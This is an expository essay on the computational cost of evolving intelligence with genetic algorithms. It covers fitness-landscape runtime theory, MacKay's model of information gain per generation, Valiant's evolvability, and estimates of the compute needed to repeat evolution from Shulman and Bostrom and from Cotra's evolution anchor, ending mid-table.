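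One explanation is that complexity stopped growing because the organisms had adapted well enough. If complexity grows mainly while a population is adapting, it should stop growing once the population has adapted, unless something in the world changes. Many researchers concluded that they needed more detailed and lifelike worlds. Clune and the POET researchers say growth stops because only the competitors change. Each improvement in one organism is a new challenge for the others, but their environment stays the same. They make the same point about programs that learn by playing against themselves, which may become superb at Go but will never learn to write a poem.

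Another explanation is that selection may not have made life more complex. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, argues that the growth of complexity in evolution is best understood as a passive trend. An organism can't be simpler than the minimum needed to reproduce, but it can always be more complex. Random changes will therefore make a few lineages more complex even if selection doesn't favour complexity, while most organisms stay simple.

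If this is right, complexity could take a very long time to evolve. In the simplest model, a lineage gains or loses one unit of complexity at random in each generation, and its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of generations. Moving 100 units away takes about 10,000 generations, and moving 1,000 units away takes about a million. Lehman and Stanley hoped that rewarding novelty directly would speed this up. The Polyworld experiments suggest that selection can also speed it up, at least for a while, so the trend need not be passive everywhere.

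The energy a brain uses may also affect what evolves. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) points out that researchers in earlier robot experiments made larger networks use more energy to see whether more efficient controllers would evolve, but gave less attention to how the networks' structure might adapt. In a simulated world, the designer decides how much energy a neuron uses and how much food a clever animal can find. Small brains will do better if neurons use a lot of energy and food is everywhere, but networks may grow without becoming any more capable if neurons use none.

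### What the designer still has to specify

Without a stated goal, nobody has to know the intermediate steps in advance, and selection no longer rejects a robot for walking away from the exit. Candidates also have less to exploit when no score represents the quality the programmer wants.

Systems selected for novelty or survival can still exploit flaws in their simulated world. A robot that passes through a wall because the simulator is faulty has done something very novel, and an organism that finds a free source of energy will leave many descendants. In Tierra it isn't clear what would count as cheating, since Ray hoped for discoveries like using a neighbour's code. Without a stated goal, the programmer has to look at what evolved and decide whether it was worth having.

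The programmer also makes choices that act as a criterion but are harder to recognise as one. For Ray these were the 32 instructions and the rules for sharing memory, and in POET they were the types of obstacle and the limits of 50 and 300. Few new courses would qualify if the lower limit were much higher, while a much lower one would waste computation on impossible courses. Lehman and Stanley suggest combining novelty with a minimum condition that every candidate has to meet before it can reproduce. In nature that condition is reproduction itself, and bacteria reproduce very well without a brain.

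To evolve a mind this way, someone would have to build a world in which intelligence keeps improving the odds of survival and simpler ways of surviving don't displace it. That may be easier than writing a formula for intelligence, because we know that intelligence evolved in one world, Earth. But we don't know which of Earth's features mattered, so a cautious designer would have to include many of them, and each one adds to the computation needed for every candidate.

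## How much selection can achieve in one generation

To estimate how much computation an evolutionary search will need, a programmer can choose the population size and measure the computation each evaluation takes, but the number of generations depends mostly on the shape of the fitness landscape. The same search on strings of the same length can take more than 10^190 times as many generations on one landscape as on another.

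### Three landscapes of 100 bits

One of the simplest evolutionary searches has a single parent. In each generation, the program copies the parent, flips each of the copy's n bits with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the parent. Each generation therefore takes one evaluation. Suppose the search starts from a random string and the goal is a string of 100 ones.

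On a smooth slope, the score is the number of ones. If i bits are still wrong, the chance that a mutation corrects one of them and changes nothing else is at least i/(en), where e is about 2.72. With 50 bits wrong, the search waits at most five or six generations on average for an improvement, and for the last bit it waits at most 272. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) gives this limit for the whole run:

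expected evaluations ≤ e × n × (1 + ln(n/2))

For 100 bits, that is 1,335 evaluations. The number grows in proportion to n log n, so a string twice as long takes a little more than twice as many.

In the second landscape, called the needle, the goal scores one and every other string scores zero. As *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) explains, trying strings gives the search no information about where the needle is. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) cites an analysis by Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer, who found that the search needs about 1.58 × 2^n evaluations. This is slightly worse than guessing at random, because a mutated copy often repeats a string the search has already tried.

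A trap function is even harder. The string of 100 ones has the highest score, but every other string scores one point for each zero. The search quickly reaches 100 zeros and then can improve only by flipping all 100 bits at once, which has a chance of (1/100)^100 per generation.

| Landscape | Evaluations for n bits | For 100 bits | Time at a billion evaluations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth slope | order of n log n | about 1,300 | about a microsecond |
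| Needle | about 1.58 × 2^n | 2 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^13 years |
| Trap | about n^n | 10^200 | 3 × 10^183 years |

On the trap, selection makes the search about 10^170 times slower than random guessing. A higher mutation rate helps. *Exponential Upper Bounds* also cites a search that adjusts its own mutation rate and needs at most on the order of 2.34^n × log n evaluations for n bits. For 100 bits, that bound is very roughly 10^37, which is too high to guarantee that the search beats random guessing.

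Landscapes with a valley that the search must jump across fall between the slope and the trap in difficulty. If the search must change k particular bits at once in a string of n bits, the time grows as n^k. With 100 bits, crossing a two-bit valley takes on the order of 10^4 evaluations, and crossing a five-bit valley takes 10^10. Avida's rewards for simple logic functions helped because they reduced the number of such jumps needed to reach EQU.

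### A bigger target and a closer start

A needle in a haystack is an extreme case, since many different genes can do the same job and many networks could presumably be intelligent. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how much a larger target helps. They considered genetic sequences of L letters, with four possible letters at each position, and counted every sequence close enough to an ideal one as a success. All other sequences were equally fit.

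A search may take too long even when the target is huge. Suppose that any sequence with at least half its letters right would work, and that a population is just short of half. A random mutation hits a right letter about half the time and always makes it wrong. When it hits a wrong letter, it corrects it only one time in three. So a mutation is about three times as likely to move a sequence away from the target as towards it. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the search time grows exponentially with the sequence length L unless the target includes sequences that are wrong in about three quarters of their positions, which is how far off a random sequence usually is.

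According to Chatterjee and colleagues, recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to L, which helps little when the search time grows exponentially with L. Running many independent searches in parallel doesn't solve the problem either if they all start far from the target.

Repeatedly starting close to the target does help. Evolution could do this by repeatedly duplicating a gene that already does something similar. If a copy of 1,000 letters is two mutations from the target, the chance that its next two mutations are the right ones is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or one in 4.5 million. Most copies mutate away from the target, but several million attempts will probably produce a success, even without selection along the way. A programmer can do the same by starting from a network that can already do most of the task, if one is available.

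### One bit or many

Selection should work best on the smooth slope, so we can use that landscape to estimate how much one generation can achieve in favourable conditions. The physicist David MacKay did this in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. MacKay measures the information gained as the increase in the number of good bits.

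If the children are mutated copies of a single parent, they face a trade-off. Selection needs differences between children, and only mutation creates them. But once most bits are good, most mutations do harm. With an average of mG mutations per child and a fraction f of good bits, the two effects are roughly:

change in good bits per generation ≈ 0.8 × √(mG) − mG × (2f − 1)

The first term is the advantage of the fitter half over the average child, and the second is the average damage. More mutation increases both, but the damage grows faster. When three quarters of the bits are good, the population gains less than one good bit per generation even at the best mutation rate. MacKay concludes that such a population gains on the order of one bit per generation and needs about G generations to make the whole genome good.

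Roughly speaking, keeping half the children amounts to one yes-or-no decision about each child. Without recombination, good mutations from different lineages can never combine, so each lineage has to collect its good bits one after another.

Recombination removes this restriction. In the sexual version of MacKay's model, a child takes each bit at random from one of two parents. Its expected fitness is the average of theirs, so mixing does no damage on average, but it creates large differences between children. Their fitness has a standard deviation proportional to √(G × f × (1 − f)), for the same reason that the number of heads in G coin tosses varies by about √G. Selecting the fitter half then gives:

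change in good bits per generation ≈ 0.62 × √(G × f × (1 − f))

With recombination, a genome of G = 10,000 bits, half of them good, gains about 31 good bits on average in one generation. The whole genome becomes good in about 2.5 × √G generations, or 250, compared with about 10,000 without recombination. MacKay concludes that recombination lets a population gain information faster by a factor of order √G and tolerate a mutation rate higher by the same factor.

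Stricter selection also speeds up the search, but the gain is small relative to the extra computation. The fitter half of a large group averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the group mean, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. Keeping one child in 1,000 therefore gains about four times as much per generation as keeping one in two, but needs 500 times as many evaluations for each survivor.

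### The human genome as an example

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits, so the genome holds six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (*Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* uses a rough figure of 700 megabytes.) The square root of six billion is about 77,000. MacKay's formula gives a gain of about 24,000 good bits per generation when half the bits are good, and about 200,000 generations to get from there to a perfect genome. Without recombination, it would take about six billion generations.

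These numbers are limits for a population in which every bit adds the same amount to fitness whatever the other bits are, not estimates of how long human evolution should have taken. On a needle or trap landscape, a good bit on its own brings no advantage, so selection can't accumulate it. In the formula, survival also depends only on fitness, whereas real animals die in accidents and programs can score well in tests by chance. Such noise slows evolution strategies too.

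Real recombination is also less thorough. Parents pass on long pieces of chromosome, so a good bit is often inherited along with bad ones nearby. Much of the genome may have little or no effect on fitness, or may affect it for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The six billion bits therefore measure how much the genome can store, and the part that matters for building a mind is probably much smaller.

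### Why the genome matters more than the brain

The human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Identifying which of about 86 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes 37 bits, so a list of all the connections would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or 460 terabytes, even without their strengths. That is around 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

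Mutation and selection act on the genome, so MacKay's formulas depend on genome size. Brain size instead affects how much computation each evaluation takes.

| What the search has to get right | Bits | Generations without recombination | Generations with recombination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small test problem | 10,000 | 10,000 | 250 |
| The human genome | 6 × 10^9 | 6 billion | 200,000 |
| A list of the brain's synapses | 3.7 × 10^15 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 150 million |

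(All the figures are for MacKay's additive model.)

A direct encoding lists every connection separately in the genome. An indirect encoding describes how to build the network, so one part of the genome can affect many connections. The small networks that computed Picbreeder's images worked this way. A similar network could take the positions of two neurons and calculate the strength of the connection between them, so fifty evolved numbers could set a million connections. In animals, genes control how cells divide, where they grow and how synapses change with experience, and much of the detailed wiring depends on that experience.

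An indirect encoding can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible networks. This is an advantage if the good networks have regularities that the encoding produces easily, such as the same circuit repeated many times. Otherwise, the search may be unable to reach them. *Algorithmically probable mutations* tested a related idea on patterns of up to 256 bits, by favouring mutations that a short program could generate. The effect on speed depended on how complex the target was compared with a random pattern. The tests were small, so the paper's prediction of much larger effects in natural evolution is still speculative.

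A single mutation in an indirect encoding can also rearrange thousands of connections, which may turn a smooth fitness landscape into a rugged one. If the genome encodes a brain that has to learn, each evaluation must include enough of a lifetime to show whether it learned anything. The search takes fewer generations, but each evaluation therefore takes more computation.

### Functions that can and can't evolve

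MacKay assumed a smooth slope. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which problems produce a landscape that selection can climb. In his theory, an organism has to respond to n conditions, each of which is either present or absent. An ideal function gives the best response to every combination, and the organism's genome encodes a function that tries to match it. Valiant writes the two responses as +1 and −1 and defines performance as:

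Perf = Σ f(x) × r(x) × D(x), summed over all combinations x

Here f is the ideal function, r is the organism's function and D(x) is the probability of meeting combination x. A perfect match scores 1, a function that is always wrong scores −1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

In each generation, the current genome produces a limited number of mutants, and each has a limited number of experiences. If any mutants score better than the current genome by more than a set margin, one of them becomes the next genome. Otherwise, selection keeps a genome that is about as good, possibly the current one. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, with high probability. The numbers of generations, mutants and experiences must grow no faster than a polynomial (a fixed power, such as n² or n⁶) in n and 1/ε, where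 ε is the permitted error.

Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions, functions such as "respond if conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all present", are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely. If this function is the ideal, an organism that always responds is wrong seven times in eight. A mutation that makes it respond only when condition 1 is present cuts the error to three in eight. Even a mutation that makes it respond only when condition 4 is present, which is irrelevant, cuts the error to one in two, because the organism responds less often. Once the organism has acquired the three conditions it needs, dropping condition 4 improves its performance again. At every stage some available mutation improves performance, and the number of generations grows only as n log(n/ε).

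A polynomial amount of computation can still be too much to be practical. Valiant's proof uses roughly n² mutants per generation, and he gives (n/ε)^6 experiences as enough to test each one. For 100 conditions and ε = 0.1, that is 10^18 experiences per mutant. The true requirement may be far lower, because the proof needs only some polynomial limit, but a programmer can't use a result of this kind to estimate how much computation to plan for.

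Parity functions, by contrast, are not evolvable. A parity function responds if an odd number of conditions in some hidden set are present. If the set is conditions 1, 3 and 4, the organism should respond when exactly one or all three are present, but not when two are. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all combinations, so even a guess that gets the hidden set almost right has a performance of 0. The fitness landscape is therefore essentially flat except at the correct set.

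More elaborate guesses don't get around this. Any one function can have a performance of 0.01 or more against at most 10,000 of the parity functions. A million mutants in each of a million generations would therefore give a detectable signal for at most 10^16 of the possible targets, out of about 10^30 with 100 conditions.

A learner that sees individual cases can solve the same problem easily. Each combination, with its correct answer, gives one equation about the hidden set, and slightly more than 100 equations are usually enough to find it. Selection fails because it uses only a total score, which doesn't show which cases the organism got wrong. Valiant acknowledges that parity may seem biologically unnatural, but says his theory predicts this, since evolution could not have relied on such functions.

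Valiant showed that every evolvable class is also learnable from statistics about the examples. Vitaly Feldman proved in *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) that a class is evolvable if and only if an algorithm can learn it from just one kind of statistic, roughly how well a proposed function agrees with the ideal one on average. So any learning method that needs only this statistic can, in principle, be rewritten as a system of mutation and selection.

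But the rewritten system may need very specialised mutations. Valiant allows any mutation rule that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, including one with a clever learning algorithm built in, so Feldman's theorem doesn't show that flipping random bits would be enough. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated Valiant's model with a genetic algorithm on six classes of function, including parity, and point out that the theory remains largely untested by experiment.

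### When every step is uphill and the climb never ends

A search can also take exponentially long without meeting a valley or a flat region. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studied NK landscapes, a standard family in which each of N genes contributes to fitness in a way that depends on K other genes. He proved that when K is at least 2, some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a local peak is exponentially long. A population starting there could keep improving, one mutation at a time, without reaching even a local peak in any realistic time.

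Kaznatcheev also showed that finding a local peak on these landscapes is as hard as any problem in PLS, a class of problems in which it is easy to check whether a small change improves a solution. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. If so, no kind of evolution can quickly reach a local peak on every NK landscape, whether it uses recombination, large jumps or an undiscovered mechanism.

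He developed the argument in a 2019 paper in *Genetics*. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes such landscapes as mountains that have effectively become mazes. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) presents a simulator for comparing this theory with actual runs on easy and hard examples.

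These are worst cases, and they don't show that typical landscapes are hard. They also matter less if the goal is a capable mind rather than the best possible one, because a population can become very capable long before it reaches a peak. On the kind of landscape Kaznatcheev describes, a population can keep improving for as long as anyone runs it, but steady improvement is no evidence that it will reach a particular level soon.

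### The unknown landscape of intelligence

Nobody knows which of these landscapes a search for intelligence would resemble. The programmer's choice of encoding, mutations and tests also partly determines the landscape, so the same goal could produce a needle with one set of choices and a gentle slope with another.

Valiant suggests that complex organisms evolved through what he calls evolvable target pursuit. Selection reaches one evolvable target, and the result becomes a building block for the next. Circuits of any complexity can evolve this way, provided each new layer is useful on its own. EQU evolved in a similar way in the Avida experiment. However, the theory doesn't specify the targets for intelligence or how many there are.

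Evolving a general learner rather than a collection of finished skills has some theoretical support. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines theories that evolution made thinking easy by equipping the mind in advance for the problems it will face. Under three such theories, no algorithm can reliably solve evolution's problem with polynomial resources, because the difficulty has only moved from thinking to evolution. Under a fourth, evolution selects general-purpose problem-solving abilities and leaves the difficult computation to the thinker, and evolution's task is tractable. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out other obstacles, and the warning about Valiant's polynomials also applies to "tractable" here.

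Estimating the number of generations from any of this would require knowing the fitness landscape in detail. Suppose a genome has a million bits and the whole route is a smooth slope except for one valley. If the valley is two bits wide, the simple search with one parent needs on the order of 10^12 evaluations to cross it. If it is three bits wide, the search needs on the order of 10^18, a million times as many. No theory predicts how wide the valleys on the way to intelligence are. Estimates of the number of generations therefore start from natural history, because evolution is the only search known to have produced a human mind.

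## How many generations, neurons and operations it would take to repeat evolution

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared artificial intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought evolved minds should give us the same confidence about building artificial ones. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

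Neither of them said that engineers would have to copy evolution's method. Shulman and Bostrom therefore separate the general claim, that intelligence can't be extremely hard to design if a blind process found it, from a narrower one about running selection on computers. They call the narrower one the argument from evolutionary algorithms:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then it is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce it.
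3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed on our ancestors.
4. Therefore, before long, genetic algorithms will be able to produce some of the things evolution produced, including human-level intelligence.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first premise. The second would be false if intelligence evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck, since a programmer might then have to simulate a vast number of planets before it evolved on one. If we accept both premises, the argument depends on how much computation repeating evolution would take and how fast computers are improving. Nobody can measure "optimisation" directly, so the published estimates count animals, neurons or arithmetic operations.

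### Generations and lifetimes

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, dates the first neurons to about 6 × 10^8 years ago, when animals separated from other organisms with complex cells. (TAI is short for transformative AI.) The number of generations since then depends on how long each one lasted:

| Average generation | Generations in 6 × 10^8 years |
|---|---|
| 4 days, as for a nematode worm in a laboratory | 55 billion |
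| 1 year | 600 million |
| 20 years, roughly as for a great ape | 30 million |

Our ancestors started as tiny sea animals with short generations and only recently became apes, so evolution probably took at least hundreds of millions of generations. In MacKay's model, which has a smooth fitness landscape, a population with recombination needed about 200,000 generations to perfect a genome as long as ours. If the average generation lasted a year, evolution had about 3,000 times as many, but its fitness landscape was rougher.

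The number of lifetimes is much larger, because each generation was a whole population. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the computer scientist Eric Baum estimated very roughly in 2004 that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. The lower figure must be too low if the count includes bacteria, since Shulman and Bostrom report that 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today. If a population of that size had divided once a year for three billion years, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^40 cells.

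Baum used his estimate to argue that evolution can't have found its designs by brute force. This conclusion holds however rough the estimate is, because even 10^40 trials are only enough to try every string of 133 bits, and the human genome holds six billion bits.

A programmer who wants to evolve a mind can probably ignore most of these creatures. Computers run on electricity, so the programmer doesn't have to re-evolve the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. Legg suggested that the ideas relevant to AI are in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Baum partly disagreed. He thought the way genomes are organised was an important product of earlier evolution, because it gave later mutations a better chance of doing something useful. On his view, a programmer who starts from the first neurons also has to supply an encoding as good as the one evolution had by then.

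### Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons

An ape's brain takes far more computation to simulate than a worm's, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than lifetimes. They start with insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately overestimate by giving every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They then multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which makes 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

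The computation needed per neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second of simulated time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide the neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as Hodgkin-Huxley. A model that represents whole groups of neurons might need 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the very simple model.

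Shulman and Bostrom then suppose that a computer has to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year:

speed needed = neurons alive × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. To get the total number of operations, we multiply the rate by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
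|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with our table, but the lower end is 1,000 times lower than their own inputs give. The paper doesn't explain the 10^31 figure. One guess is that they twice subtracted the three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for the model that needs the least computation. Their range is often repeated, but 10^34 to 10^44 would be more accurate.

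The difference affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even another century of growth in computing power at the same rate would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, reached 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate adds almost 15 orders of magnitude, which would bring a machine like the K computer to about 8 × 10^30 FLOP/s. That is within a year's growth of 10^31 but still about 1,200 times too slow for 10^34, so the conclusion is much safer with the corrected figure.

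### The evolution anchor

Cotra wanted to forecast when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six quantities from biology as guides to how much computation the training might take. The largest of them, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans:

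10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal in this formula is a nematode. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive at any time run from 10^20 to 10^22, and Cotra uses the middle of that range. The well-studied nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she estimates that each nematode performs roughly 10,000 operations per second. Together, the nematodes perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would add almost as much, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

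All the inputs are rounded. For example, 6 × 10^8 years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, but Cotra also describes the period as about a billion years, which would be 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. She says she did not investigate these inputs very thoroughly and expects that more research could easily improve them.

We can now compare her total with Shulman and Bostrom's. A *C. elegans* worm has 302 neurons, so we can convert Cotra's figures for animals into figures for neurons:

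| Input | Cotra | Shulman and Bostrom, very simple neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 3 × 10^23 | 10^25 | 33 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 33 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Seconds | 10^16 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 3 |
| Total FLOP | 10^41 | 3 × 10^44 | about 3,000 |

So the gap comes mostly from using insects instead of worms and from the computation per neuron, in nearly equal parts. Shulman and Bostrom's total is only three times Cotra's with the simplest neuron model, but 40 billion times hers with the most detailed one. The choice of neuron model therefore affects the total far more than a more careful count of animals could.

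The most detailed neuron models are probably unnecessary. Biologists use them to reproduce the electrical behaviour of a real cell, while a programmer needs only something that does the same job in a brain. But nobody knows exactly how much computation that job takes. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* notes that estimates for one human brain range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is about 12,000 FLOP/s per human neuron, roughly 350 times the figure for a worm neuron, largely because a human neuron has many more synapses.

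### A world for the animals to live in

Both estimates count only what happens inside nervous systems. Sempere objects in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* that a neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so the computer also has to simulate the animal's surroundings. In our opening example of a small evolved network, simulating the world took five sixths of the operations.

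Sempere doesn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. His lower example is the video game Minecraft, which he estimates needs a computer of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. His upper example is an Earth-sized planet simulated as precisely as weather forecasters simulate the atmosphere, and he mentions a forecasting supercomputer of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the Minecraft hardware for a billion years would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and that an older atmospheric simulator would add 4 × 10^29. Neither would noticeably change a total of 10^41.

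But those figures are for one game and one atmosphere, and 10^21 worms couldn't share one computer. If each worm had its own computer running Minecraft, simulating the environments would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, 50 million times as much as simulating the nervous systems.

One reply to Sempere divides a fixed amount of computing power over the Earth's surface. Allowing 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment raises the total by 40%, which is negligible in an estimate this rough. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so a patch ten metres by ten gets about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, slightly more than Minecraft needs. The simulation could also use less computing power on patches where nothing is happening.

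This works well for large animals but less well for worms. Ten billion animals of human size would have 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, enough to simulate their surroundings in fine detail. But an average patch contains 200 million worms, and each would get 4,000 FLOP/s for its body, its food and the soil around it, which is less than Cotra allows for its nervous system. The reply therefore succeeds only if the worms can live in a very crude world, or if the programmer can leave most of them out.

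Ahuja and Schmidt also describe a review by Jennifer Lin, who argues that repeating evolution needs at least three things the anchor omits: a complex environment, as wide a range of possible brain designs as evolution explored, and bodies that connect the brains to the environment. Given the state of virtual reality, she doesn't expect the simulation to be a technical obstacle. She thinks it could take a significant part of the total computation but doesn't estimate how much.

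At the far extreme, the blogger Meandering moose proposes simulating life atom by atom. With 10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people, a factor of a million for everything else and 10^16 seconds, this takes 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think even this is too low because it allows only one operation per atom per second. They also call the factor of a million arbitrary.

Shulman and Bostrom think such extreme pessimism is probably unjustified. They think a world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. They also consider putting the evolving minds into robots, so that the physics would not have to be simulated. But the robots would live in real time, so repeating important steps of evolution could take millions of years.

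Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce human intelligence, and gave up. They could not decide how finely to simulate it, how large it should be or which other species it needed. They also noticed that an estimate for a simplified world would be based on a guess about what evolution might have needed, rather than on what it actually took. Using 10^41 as a limit on the computation needed to repeat evolution therefore means assuming that a world that takes fairly little computation to simulate would be good enough.

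### Estimates from sunlight

A different way to estimate evolution's computation is to start from the energy that was available. Ahuja and Schmidt report a calculation by Ege Erdil, which treats the whole Earth as a computer powered by the Sun. It uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information:

minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

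Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of outer space, the minimum is 3 × 10^−23 joules. The Earth's energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year could therefore power about 10^47 erasures a year.

Erdil then reduces this figure in four steps:

- Each operation probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
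- Evolution used only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the Earth's energy.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, which raises the minimum by a factor of 100.

Together these reductions lower the estimate by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settles on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The full range of his reductions would give 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP, all above Cotra's estimate.

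Ahuja and Schmidt use the efficiency of a human being in place of the physical minimum. They assume that people get more computation from a joule than the average joule of sunlight on Earth produced. Their upper bounds are 6 × 10^40 FLOP based on the brain's energy use and 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on the whole body's. They prefer the lower bound, which is a fifth of Cotra's figure.

This result is hard to reproduce from their description. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times their bound. They must have made further deductions or assumed a much less efficient brain, but they don't mention a reduction of that size. A large deduction would be reasonable, because plants capture only a little of the sunlight and nervous systems use only a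 little of what plants capture. If each share were one thousandth, the result would be 2 × 10^41, twice Cotra's figure, and if each were one ten-thousandth, it would be 2 × 10^39. The bound therefore depends mainly on how much of life's energy went into nervous systems.

An energy estimate also can't set a limit on how much computing a programmer would have to do to imitate the animals' world, even though sunlight limits how much computing the animals themselves did. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that a computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses.

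### What a programmer could leave out

These figures describe what evolution did, and a programmer could avoid repeating much of it. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have been lethal many times before, and it doesn't use the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects. In a very dangerous environment, selection for intelligence is weak because most animals die before they can benefit from learning. A programmer could change all this, and could also test an animal's abilities without simulating its whole life.

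To illustrate how uncertain such savings are, Shulman and Bostrom say they could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These savings would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 respectively. A machine of 10^12 FLOP/s could perform 10^16 FLOP in under three hours. After decades of experiments on much faster computers, we can be confident that evolving a human-level mind takes more computation than that. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude is believable only if the starting figure is close to the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, where it would leave 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

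Cotra suggests using smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. The number of animals in nature depends on the food supply, not on how many would make efficient use of computation. Suppose a useful mutation occurs once in 10^9 births. In a population of 10^21, it occurs a trillion times per generation, and nearly all of those copies are redundant. A population of 10^10 would still produce about ten copies of it per generation.

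The saving is less certain if progress sometimes needs two mutations at once, as it does in a fitness landscape with valleys. If a particular pair occurs once in 10^18 births, a population of 10^21 produces it 1,000 times per generation, while a population of 10^10 would need 100 million generations on average to produce it once. The nematodes also belong to many species that don't interbreed, so they were never a single population, and most of their computation took place in lineages that did not lead to humans. A programmer could leave out those lineages, but only after finding out which ones they are.

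Cotra decided not to lower her estimate for these savings. She also left out some of the computation needed, such as that for evolving the cells from which neurons developed and for simulating DNA, which for the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She assumed that the omissions on the two sides roughly cancel, and admitted that this was a fudge.

### Compared with today's training runs

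The largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends. Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is 2 × 10^14 times as much. Developers often keep such figures secret, so someone may have used more than Grok 4's total since it came out in 2025.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020. The time needed to reach a target at a constant rate of growth is:

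years = log(target / 5 × 10^26) / log(yearly growth)

At fivefold growth a year, reaching 10^41 FLOP would take about 20 years, counted from Grok 4. The table also gives the time for the other estimates and for growth of 2.5 times a year, which is how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Years at 5× | Years at 2.5× |
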